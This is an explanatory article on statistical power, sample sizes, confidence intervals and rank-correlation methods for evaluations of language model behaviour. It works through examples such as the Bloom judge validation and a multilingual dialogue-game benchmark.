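# Statistical power and sample size in evaluations of language model behaviour

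## What a behaviour study measures and what statistical power means

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. It rises with the number of observations and falls with the noise in them, so researchers can estimate it before they collect data and choose a sample size accordingly. A study with low power will usually miss a real effect, and readers may then conclude that the effect doesn't exist when the study had too little data to detect it.

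An evaluation of a language model is an experiment in which evaluators give the model a set of prompts or tasks and score its responses. Yet *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) pointed out that the evaluation literature had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning experiments. Official guidance now covers some of this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a best-practice document from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to use power analysis where they can when deciding how many test items to run. But it deals mostly with tests of capability and leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. In propensity evaluations, the behaviour is often rare and the sample is often small.

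### The typical study

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates such evaluations. Language models write scenarios meant to bring out a behaviour such as self-preservation or sabotage, then play the user and simulate any tools while the target model responds. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. For each of 16 models and four behaviours, Gupta and colleagues ran suites of 100 transcripts and reported the share that scored 7 or more. To check the judge, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their labels with the scores of 11 candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores (Spearman 0.86).

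Many behaviour studies have the same form as that check. Researchers give each transcript two scores, then calculate one number that relates the scores across a few dozen cases. In these studies, an item is one prompt, scenario or transcript on which researchers score a model's behaviour. The outcome is the behaviour measured on that item, either as a severity rating or, if researchers run the item several times, as the share of runs in which the behaviour appears. The predictor is the score whose relation to the outcome the study measures. It might be a judge's rating, the output of a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), or the model's own forecast of what it will do.

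Researchers usually measure the relation between predictor and outcome with a rank correlation or an AUC. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. For an AUC, the researcher picks a cut-off on the outcome and calls every item that reaches it a high-outcome case. The AUC is the chance that a random high-outcome case has a higher predictor score than a random item below the cut-off, with ties counting as half.

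In an invented study with numbers meant to be typical, a researcher writes 100 scenarios and runs one model ten times on each. The behaviour never appears in 70 scenarios, appears in some runs but fewer than half in 22, and appears in at least half the runs in 8. With the cut-off at one half, those last 8 are the high-outcome cases, and their share of all scenarios, the prevalence, is 8%. The researcher has also asked the model to forecast how often it would show the behaviour in each scenario, and wants to know whether the forecasts correlate with the outcomes.

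### Which count matters

The researcher could truthfully give this study's sample size as 1,000, 100, 8 or 1. Each is a count of a different thing and matters for a different purpose.

| Count | In the invented study | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per item | 10 (1,000 in all) | How precisely the study measures each item's rate |
| Items | 100 | The mean rate over items; a rank correlation over items |
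| High-outcome cases | 8 | An AUC |
| Models | 1 | Any correlation across models |

Statistical power can differ widely between analyses in the same study. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. It compares two conditions with 1,200 responses each, finds a difference of 12.8 percentage points, and estimates the power of that comparison at above 0.99. For a single model, there are only 200 responses per condition, and power drops to between 0.42 and 0.80. The study also computes a correlation across its six models. The sample size for that correlation is 6, regardless of how many responses each model's score is based on. The correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, which includes strong correlations in either direction. The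 study estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

Runs and items are easier to confuse, since both add rows to the data file. Which matters more depends on what the researcher wants to know about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. If the invented study is only about its 100 scenarios, enough extra runs will give a precise estimate of each scenario's rate. If the scenarios stand for a wider population, as they nearly always do, some of the error comes from which 100 the researcher wrote, and extra runs can't remove that error. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the wider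 universe.

Repeating runs matters more for some scenarios than for others. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those with very high or very low average scores got about the same result each time, while scores for those in the middle varied widely.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and the two kinds of error

The standard error of an estimate is how far it typically falls from the true value because of sampling. For a mean over $n$ independent items, it is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and for a share $p$ of items, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the invented study, the prevalence of 8% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/100}$, or 2.7 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

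A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. It is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Coverage is the rate at which a method's intervals actually contain the true value, which may differ from the stated 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes a long series of intervals from valid models, not any single interval. They also explain that an interval can be read as the set of effect sizes that a test of the data would not reject at the 5% level, which is often the more useful reading for a small study.

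To test for an effect, a researcher starts from a test hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero, and computes a P value. This is the probability of a result at least as far from the statistical model's prediction as the one observed, if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the model were correct. If the P value is at or below a cut-off, the significance level $\alpha$, the researcher rejects the hypothesis and counts the result as a detection. Greenland and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ is part of the design and should not change once the data are in, whereas the P value is a result.

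Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is detecting an effect that does not exist, and its rate is $\alpha$, conventionally set at 5%. A Type II error is failing to detect an effect that does exist. Its rate is $\beta$, and power is $1-\beta$. Both depend on how large the effect is, so a study's power must be stated for a particular effect size.

The minimum detectable effect turns the question round: it is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. There is a short derivation for any estimate whose sampling errors follow a normal curve. To count as a detection at the 5% level, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, estimates would fall on either side of the line equally often, and power would be only 50%. For 80% of estimates to clear the line, the true effect must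 lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

One study in five will still miss a true effect of exactly this size, and some studies will detect smaller ones, so the figure is a planning convention rather than a strict limit on what a study can detect.

Readers can use the factor of 2.8 to check a published result quickly. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how stored memories drift when one language model takes over from another, found a difference of 0.009 over 172 items, with a confidence interval that included zero. Its standard errors imply a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033. The required sample grows with the square of the ratio between the minimum detectable effect and the observed one, so detecting a difference of 0.009 would take about 10 to 15 times as many items, as the paper reports.

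For a paired comparison over 100 items, the size of the invented study, the same arithmetic gives $2.8/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.28 standard deviations of the differences. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports the same figure for its 100 items. It also compares 37 models in 666 pairs, and to limit false detections across so many tests it lowers $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.000075. This raises the minimum detectable effect to 0.48. Testing many things at once makes a study harder mainly by raising the minimum detectable effect in this way, and the increase is modest relative to the change in threshold. Here, a threshold several hundred times stricter raised the detectable effect by about 70%.

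Pooling runs lets a study detect smaller differences. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional narrative sways the decisions of language models. With 20 runs per condition, it reports a minimum detectable difference of 0.44 in the approval rate (its formula gives 0.42), so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. Over all 14,618 runs, the figure falls to 0.022. This lower figure is valid only to the extent that the runs are independent, and runs that share a prompt or a template tend to produce similar results.

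### Miller's sample-size formula

Power calculations for language model evaluations usually start from Miller's formula for comparing the mean scores of two models. Both models answer the same $n$ questions, and the analyst analyses the difference between their scores on each question. This pairing increases power because models tend to score poorly on the same questions, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty.

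Miller splits the score on a question into two parts: the average that the model would reach if it answered that question endlessly, and the luck of the particular run. The number of independent questions needed to detect a true mean difference $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ and $z_\beta$ are 1.96 and 0.84, as before. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances of models A and B, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per question. Adding questions reduces the error from all three sources of variance, whereas adding runs per question reduces only the error from run-to-run variance.

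In the worked example there is no run-to-run noise, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, and the analyst wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power at the 5% level. The formula gives $7.85 \times (1/9) / 0.0009$, or about 969 questions, which is the basis for Miller's advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake. Miller derives it for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but under those conditions the variance of the difference is 1/12, which requires about 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The order of magnitude is the same either way, but this modest change in the assumed correlation reduces the required number of questions by a quarter.

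Solving the formula for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable effect of an evaluation whose size is already fixed. With the first example's inputs but 100 questions instead of 969, the minimum detectable effect is 9.3 points. Miller's second example has 198 questions and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but even unlimited runs would only lower it to 6.6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats this example, adding that neither the model nor the questions became more accurate, and advises readers to estimate the variance from a pilot and then allow a margin. The margin needs to be generous for rare behaviours, because at a prevalence of 8%, a pilot of 20 items contains no high-outcome case about one time in five.

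In practice, studies that look for differences of a few percentage points need samples of about this size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models do not mention in their stated reasoning, used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs at its final stage. The 52 biases it detected averaged 3.4 percentage points, and even with samples this large, 17 of them had 95% intervals that included zero.

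The formula applies to means, because it requires a score for each item that the analyst can average and a variance for that score. It doesn't apply to a rank correlation, which depends on how each item ranks relative to all the others, or to an AUC, which compares high-outcome cases with the rest in pairs. The general relation between power, effect size and standard error still holds for these statistics, but the standard error is different, and so is the count that determines it.

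### Why large-sample formulas fail on small counts

Everything so far relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that the mean of many independent observations approximately follows a normal curve, whatever the distribution of the observations. The approximation can be poor when there are few observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests how accurate intervals based on the theorem are in evaluations with few items.

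They did this by simulation, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in total. They then built intervals by several methods and counted how often each contained the true rate. At 100 items, the intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should have. Coverage was worse for smaller data sets. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained the true rate less often than they should have.

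The problem comes mainly from the standard error, which the analyst has to estimate from the same few observations as the share itself. When the observed share is too close to zero by chance, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ also gives too small a standard error, so the estimates furthest below the true share get the narrowest intervals. If all the items score alike, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because every resample of identical scores is identical. A milder problem is an interval that extends below zero, which at 100 items happens whenever one to three show the behaviour. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

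Their average over all rates from 0 to 1 if anything overstates the coverage in behaviour studies, where rates are near the bottom of that range. Suppose the true prevalence is 8% and a researcher samples 100 items. Calculated from the binomial distribution, the coverage of the standard 95% interval is 89.6%. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low, because in 9% of such studies the researcher sees four or fewer high-outcome cases and the whole interval lies below 8%. The standard method therefore tends to make a rare behaviour look rarer than it is.

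Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single share, and both take a line of code. The Wilson interval avoids the unreliable standard error. It takes each candidate value for the true rate, works out what the standard error would be if that value were correct, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 such standard errors of the observed share. Solving the resulting quadratic gives, for an observed share $\hat{p}$ over $N$ items and $z = 1.96$,

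$$\frac{\hat{p} + z^2/2N}{1 + z^2/N} \;\pm\; \frac{z/2N}{1 + z^2/N}\sqrt{4N\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

This interval is centred somewhat closer to one half than the observed share is, which keeps it from shrinking to zero width or extending outside the range from 0 to 1. At a true prevalence of 8% and 100 items, its coverage is 96%.

The other replacement is a Bayesian credible interval. The analyst starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes in $N$ items, the analyst's distribution for the rate is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$, and the middle 95% of it is the 95% credible interval. Given the starting assumption, this interval contains the true rate with 95% probability. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least its nominal coverage, but it is usually wider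 than necessary.

| Observed | Standard interval | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 items | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 4.2% to 15.0% |
| 0 of 100 items | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 0 of 10 runs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |

The last row applies to each of the 70 scenarios in the invented study where the behaviour never appeared. Any one of these scenarios could have a true rate above one in four despite ten runs without the behaviour, though it would be very surprising if all 70 did.

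The Bayesian interval depends on its starting assumption, and nobody believes that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely when a behaviour is rare. Bowyer and colleagues tested this assumption on data whose true rates were clustered, in one case around one sixth. The intervals were too wide at small sample sizes, which is safer than being too narrow, and they improved quickly as items were added. The researchers decline to name a sample size at which the standard formula becomes trustworthy, because it depends too much on the data. They argue that the alternatives have no drawback when the sample turns out to be large.

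Statistics that are not simple averages of independent scores, such as F1 scores, rank correlations and AUCs, need even more care. For the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall, the standard formula requires a further approximation, and bootstrap intervals again covered the true value less often than they should have.

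## Rank correlations over few items or few models

When a rank correlation covers very few cases, the analyst can list every possible ordering and count how often chance alone would produce an agreement at least as close as the observed one. The Wilson interval and the Beta distribution don't apply, because a rank correlation isn't based on a success rate.

### Computing rho and tau by hand

In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle in 30 languages, including the 24 official languages of the EU. A program scored each model from 0 to 100 on whether it kept to the rules and how well it played. To see how these scores relate to established benchmarks, the researchers ranked five of the models by their English scores and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on four benchmarks, including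 GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Game score | Rank | GPQA score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 1 | 92.8 | 2 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 2 | 93.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 3 | 87.0 | 5 | −2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 4 | 91.2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 5 | 90.1 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. When there are no ties, it reduces to a formula in the rank differences $d_i$:

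$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences here are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so rho is $1 - 48/120$, or 0.6.

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings order three of them differently: GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.8, and Nemotron-3-Ultra against each of the two models below it. The other seven pairs are concordant, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, the value Hakimov and colleagues report.

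For the same data, rho is 0.6 and tau is 0.4. Tau is usually the smaller of the two, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a rho from another. Tau is easier to interpret because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, here 70%. Rho squares the rank differences, which gives more weight to a single large displacement. Nemotron-3-Ultra's fall of two places accounts for half of the total squared difference of 8.

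### What five models can show

If the two rankings were unrelated, each of the $5! = 120$ possible orderings of the five models would be equally likely. Only one ordering gives perfect agreement. Four others swap a single pair of neighbours, which gives a rho of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8. The probability of a rho of at least 0.9 by chance is therefore 5 in 120, a P value of 0.042. The next possible rho is 0.8, and 8 orderings give a rho at least that high, for a P value of 0.067. A study of five models therefore needs a rho of at least 0.9 to get a P value below 0.05.

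Those are one-sided P values, which count only agreement in the predicted direction. A two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, which doubles the P value. With five models, a rho of 0.9 then has a P value of 0.083, and only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant, with a P value of 2 in 120, or 0.017. With four models, even perfect agreement has a two-sided P value of 0.083, so no result can be significant. Significance requires a rho of at least 0.89 with six models and about 0.65 with ten.

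The other three comparisons were with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Counting orderings gives exact P values for all four:

| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Discordant pairs | Orderings that agree at least as well | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
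| LMArena | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 14 of 120 | 0.117 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.40 | 3 of 10 | 29 of 120 | 0.242 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 4 of 10 | 49 of 120 | 0.408 |
| BrowseComp | 0.00 | 5 of 10 | 71 of 120 | 0.592 |

Even the strongest of these correlations would occur by chance about one time in nine. Hakimov and colleagues recognise this and call the coefficients "descriptive rather than significant". They still draw a conclusion from the order of the four values. Agreement falls as the benchmark moves away from interactive language use, which they say is to be expected if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss.

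That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because each step from 0.60 down to 0.00 amounts to a single pair of models changing order. In English, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are only 0.8 points apart. Each model played one set of 400 games per language, and the researchers warn against reading anything into small differences. For comparison, a simple share of 65% over 400 games has a standard error of 2.4 points. If those two models changed places, tau would no longer decline steadily, because it would fall to 0.20 for GPQA Diamond and 0.00 for Humanity's Last Exam but rise to 0.20 for BrowseComp.

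Single models matter just as much. Nemotron-3-Ultra is third in the games but 91st on LMArena. If that makes it last of the five on LMArena, it accounts for both discordant pairs, and tau would be 1.00 instead of 0.60 without it. Dropping it from the GPQA comparison raises tau from 0.40 to 0.67. Anyone with a correlation over a handful of models should repeat it with each model left out in turn, which takes a minute and is often more informative than the P value.

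### An interval for larger samples

Counting orderings becomes impractical quickly (ten models already have 3.6 million), and it gives only a P value. For an interval, the standard method starts from a transformation that Ronald Fisher introduced for the Pearson correlation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so when the true value is high, estimates pile up just below the limit and trail off on the other side. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near the ends:

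$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

On the new scale, sampling errors are close to normal and about equally large whatever the true correlation. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed this standard error for a transformed Spearman correlation:

$$\text{SE}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

The analyst transforms the observed rho, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms both ends back. Suppose the forecasts in the invented study had a rho of 0.3 with the outcomes over its 100 scenarios. Then $z$ is 0.310, its standard error is 0.104, and the interval is 0.106 to 0.513 on the transformed scale, or 0.11 to 0.47 on the original scale. The researcher could say that the forecasts carry some information, but not whether it is a little or a fair amount.

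The standard error also gives a sample size. For 80% power, the transformed correlation must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as for any other estimate. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 3 + \frac{7.85\,(1+\rho^2/2)}{z^2}$$

which comes to about 198 items for a true rho of 0.2, 89 for 0.3 and 33 for 0.5. For the Pearson correlation, MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from a Cambridge brain-research unit, quotes an even simpler rule: $8/r^2$ observations give at least 80% power. (The 8 is 2.8 squared, rounded up.) The rule gives 200, 89 and 32, which is close enough for a first plan. The term $\rho^2/2$ is what ranking costs relative to Pearson, and it matters only for strong correlations. Without it, a correlation of 0.5 needs 29 observations, the figure that the study of agentic scaffolding gave for its correlation across models.

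| Items | 95% interval around an observed rho of 0.5 | Smallest true rho detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.20 to 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.38 to 0.60 | 0.20 |

The minimum detectable rho for the invented study is therefore about 0.28, if we ignore for now that 70 of its scenarios tie at zero.

Bonett and Wright argue that whether a correlation is exactly zero is often a dull question, and that researchers should instead choose a sample size that gives an interval of the width they want. Their procedure takes two steps. The researcher first guesses the correlation and gets an initial sample size from a simple formula. They then work out how wide the Fisher interval would be at that size, and scale the sample by the square of the ratio of that width to the desired one. A true rho of 0.5 takes 33 items to detect, but 246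 to estimate with an interval 0.2 wide, or 111 with an interval 0.3 wide. Weaker correlations need more items. For a width of 0.2, the number rises from 72 at a rho of 0.8 to 382 at a rho of 0.1.

On the transformed scale, Kendall's tau has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.437/(n-4)}$. Switching from Spearman's rho to tau saves little data. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, tau is 0.33 and rho is 0.48, and detecting that relation with 80% power takes about 33 items with tau and 35 with rho. Bonett and Wright's tables show a much larger difference, with 99 items for tau and 246 for rho to get a confidence interval of width 0.2 at a correlation of 0.5. This is mostly an effect of the scale, because a tau of 0.5 is a stronger relation than a rho of 0.5.

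The formula could be better known. Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, bootstrapped his Spearman intervals on the grounds that no formula exists. He had Google's Gemma 3 score 104,187 journal articles from 34 fields and correlated its scores with the average expert rating of each article's department. Most fields had samples so large that the choice of method hardly matters, but the formula helps interpret the results from the small ones. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields and significant in 30. The other four had 426 articles or fewer, and the smallest field, classics, had 54. At the study's average correlation of 0.24, a sample of 54 would give a significant result only about 40% of the time, so a non-significant result in so small a field is no evidence that the model's scores fail there.

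### Where the formula breaks down

Bonett and Wright checked their interval by simulation, drawing 20,000 samples for each combination of seven true correlations and four sample sizes. Coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.8%. With an older standard error, which uses a constant 1.06 in place of $1+\rho^2/2$, coverage fell as low as 89.5% when the true $\rho$ was 0.95. But their smallest sample was 20, they claim accuracy only for correlations below 0.95, and their data, which were normal or order-preserving transformations of normal data, had no ties.

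With five models, the formula gives an interval too wide to be of much use. For the rho of 0.6 between the game scores and GPQA Diamond, the interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98. If the two measures rank the five models identically, rho is 1 and the formula gives no interval, because the transformation divides by zero.

Ties are a different problem, since they occur in samples of any size. Severity ratings from 1 to 10 produce them, as does any behaviour that most scenarios don't elicit. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) tested confidence intervals on continuous and discrete data. Intervals built without Fisher's transformation had coverage somewhat off the intended level when a small sample had a strong correlation, especially with discrete data, and the transformation improved coverage. These results are reassuring about moderate ties and support using the transformation by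 default.

A permutation test is one of two common alternatives when the formula is in doubt. It extends the counting of the 120 orderings to larger samples. The analyst keeps one list of scores fixed, shuffles the other, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The P value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, counting the observed arrangement among them. Ties do not invalidate the test, because every shuffle contains the same ties as the data. The test assumes that any score could equally well have gone with any item, which is false if some items are variants of each other. It tests only whether the two lists are related and gives no interval. For a judge model that plainly tracks human ratings, the P value would be tiny and add no new information.

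The bootstrap gives an interval for a rank correlation. The analyst draws $n$ items from the data with replacement, computes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Drawing with replacement repeats items, which is a problem for ranks because two copies of an item tie with each other. A typical resample of 40 items leaves out more than a third of them and has copies of others in their place. The method fails with five models. Only 4% of resamples contain all five, and if the two rankings of the original five agree perfectly, they also agree in every resample, which gives an interval from 1 to 1. The bootstrap produces the same false certainty for a behaviour that never appears in the sample.

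*The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) simulated several kinds of bootstrap interval for Spearman's rho on count data. With 10 observations and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, the average interval width was more than 1 in nearly every case, although rho can only range from -1 to 1. Coverage came close to the intended 95% only from about 50 observations. Smoothing the bootstrap may help a little. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) tested a version that draws new points scattered around the observed ranks instead of copying them exactly, so resamples have no ties. For Kendall's tau, the smoothed bootstrap's intervals had higher coverage than those from the ordinary bootstrap or the normal approximation, and were also the shortest. For rho, coverage was again higher, at almost the same length. The method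 suits data without ties, which limits its use for rating scales.

None of these methods creates information. At 10 items, an honest interval is very wide however one computes it.

### Comparing two judges: Bloom's validation

Gupta and colleagues tested 11 candidate judges for Bloom against 40 hand-labelled transcripts, a larger and more careful check than most. Anthropic, the AI company that released Bloom, published the correlations to three decimals, and they range from 0.856 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.234 for GPT-OSS-120B. Bonett and Wright's formula gives confidence intervals for these correlations.

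| Judge | Spearman's rho with human scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

These intervals are approximate, since 40 scores on a ten-point scale must include many ties. Still, it seems safe to conclude that Claude Opus 4.1 ranks transcripts much as the human labellers do, and that it matches them more closely than GPT-OSS-120B does. It is harder to say whether it also does better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their intervals overlap from 0.72 to 0.87, but for two reasons this does not show that the two judges are indistinguishable, though many readers would conclude that it does.

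Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the two estimates come from separate data. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are $2 \times 1.96$ standard errors apart. But the errors of independent estimates partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of each estimate, and a difference of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.96$ standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals not to overlap therefore requires a difference about 40% larger than necessary, which amounts to testing at roughly the 0.6% level instead of 5%.

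The more important reason here is that both judges scored the same 40 transcripts, and the researchers compared both with the same human labels. If the sample contains several transcripts with ambiguous behaviour or heavy technical jargon, both correlations fall. Anthropic reports that the two judges' scores correlate at 0.852 with each other, as strongly as the better judge's scores do with the humans'. Most of the sampling error is therefore shared and cancels in the difference between the correlations, as shared difficulty does when two models answer the same questions, but the separate intervals don't account for this.

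A paired bootstrap can test whether one judge's scores correlate better with a human's than another judge's do. The analyst draws 40 transcripts with replacement from the original 40, keeping the human's score and both judges' scores together for each transcript. The analyst then computes each judge's rank correlation with the human and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences forms an interval for the difference between the judges. If the interval excludes zero, the data are enough to distinguish them. The analyst must not resample separately for each judge, because that discards the pairing.

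The paired test requires the individual scores, but the three published correlations allow a rough forecast of its result. A standard formula for two Pearson correlations that share a variable gives a correlation of about 0.65 between the two judges' sampling errors. On Fisher's scale, the judges are 0.31 apart. If they had scored separate sets of transcripts, the standard error of that difference would be 0.27, and the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. With the pairing, the standard error falls to 0.16, and the gap is 2.0 standard errors. The paired test may well favour Claude Opus 4.1 despite the overlap, but this forecast is weak evidence because the result is borderline and the formulas were not designed for rank correlations. If the true gap is as large as the observed one, detecting it with 80% power would take about 77 shared transcripts, or more than 200 per judge if the judges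 scored separate transcripts.

More transcripts would not fix every problem with the comparison. Gupta and colleagues note that these two judges probably did best partly because the team had refined the judging prompts on those models' mistakes. The winner is also the best of 11, so its measured correlation is somewhat inflated. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, and the correlation of 0.86 is calculated across all of them. A judge could reach a high value by recognising which behaviours show up strongly in the sample and which hardly appear, even if it ranked transcripts poorly within each behaviour. A researcher who plans to use the judge only on sabotage has almost no direct evidence of how well it does there.

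The correlation may not be the best measure for Bloom's purposes. Bloom's headline figure counts transcripts that score 7 or more, so a judge needs to put transcripts on the right side of that threshold, and the order among mild cases hardly matters. The team checked this by sorting scores into low, medium and high groups, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most consistently in the low and high groups.

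### More items or more models

Behaviour studies compute rank correlations over transcripts or over models, and the two look alike in a table of results. In Bloom's validation, each point is a transcript, so labelling more transcripts adds points. The comparison of the dialogue games with other benchmarks has only five points, one for each model, and more games would make each model's score more precise without adding points.

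*STRABLE* (2026) measured how much a ranking improves with more data. It ranks hundreds of methods for learning from tables that contain text, using a benchmark of 108 such tables. Rankings on two separate sets of 54 tables had a tau of about 0.86, which means that they disagreed on 7% of pairs of methods. By extrapolation, the ranking on all 108 tables should have a tau of about 0.93 with the ranking that unlimited tables would give. More games per model would likewise bring the ranking in the EU study closer to the true order, and would settle whether GLM-5.2 really belongs above DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Noise in the scores also affects the size of the correlation, because it scrambles ranks and usually pulls rho and tau towards zero.

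If the five models had played a million games each, their ranks would be beyond dispute and a tau of 0.60 would be exactly right for these models, but its one-sided P value would still be 0.117. The study would still have only five models from which to judge whether models in general that are good at dialogue games tend to do well on LMArena. Hakimov and colleagues ran roughly 108,000 games in all, but for this question, about 30 more models with a few hundred games each would have helped more than any number of extra games. Each added model would also need scores on the other benchmarks, a requirement that limited the comparison to five of the nine models.

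In the same study, the researchers also correlated each model's scores in the 30 languages with the economic weight of those languages. These correlations have more points because each point is a language. Rho ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 for the seven open-weight models and was −0.13 and −0.02 for the two commercial models. Thirty points are enough to separate the extremes, since the interval for 0.78 runs from 0.55 to 0.90 and the one for −0.02 from −0.38 to 0.34. They don't clearly separate the commercial models from the weakest open-weight model, whose interval is −0.16 to 0.54. Here too, the comparison should be paired, since all the models were tested in the same languages.

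Averaging repeated runs reduces noise in each item's score, just as averaging over items reduces noise in each model's score, so it helps only to the extent that the item scores were noisy. When Thelwall averaged five scores per article instead of using one, Gemma's correlation with the experts rose by at most 2%, because Gemma had given 95.7% of articles the same score all five times. Google's Gemini gave the same score all five times to only 45% of articles, and averaging raised its correlation by 8%.

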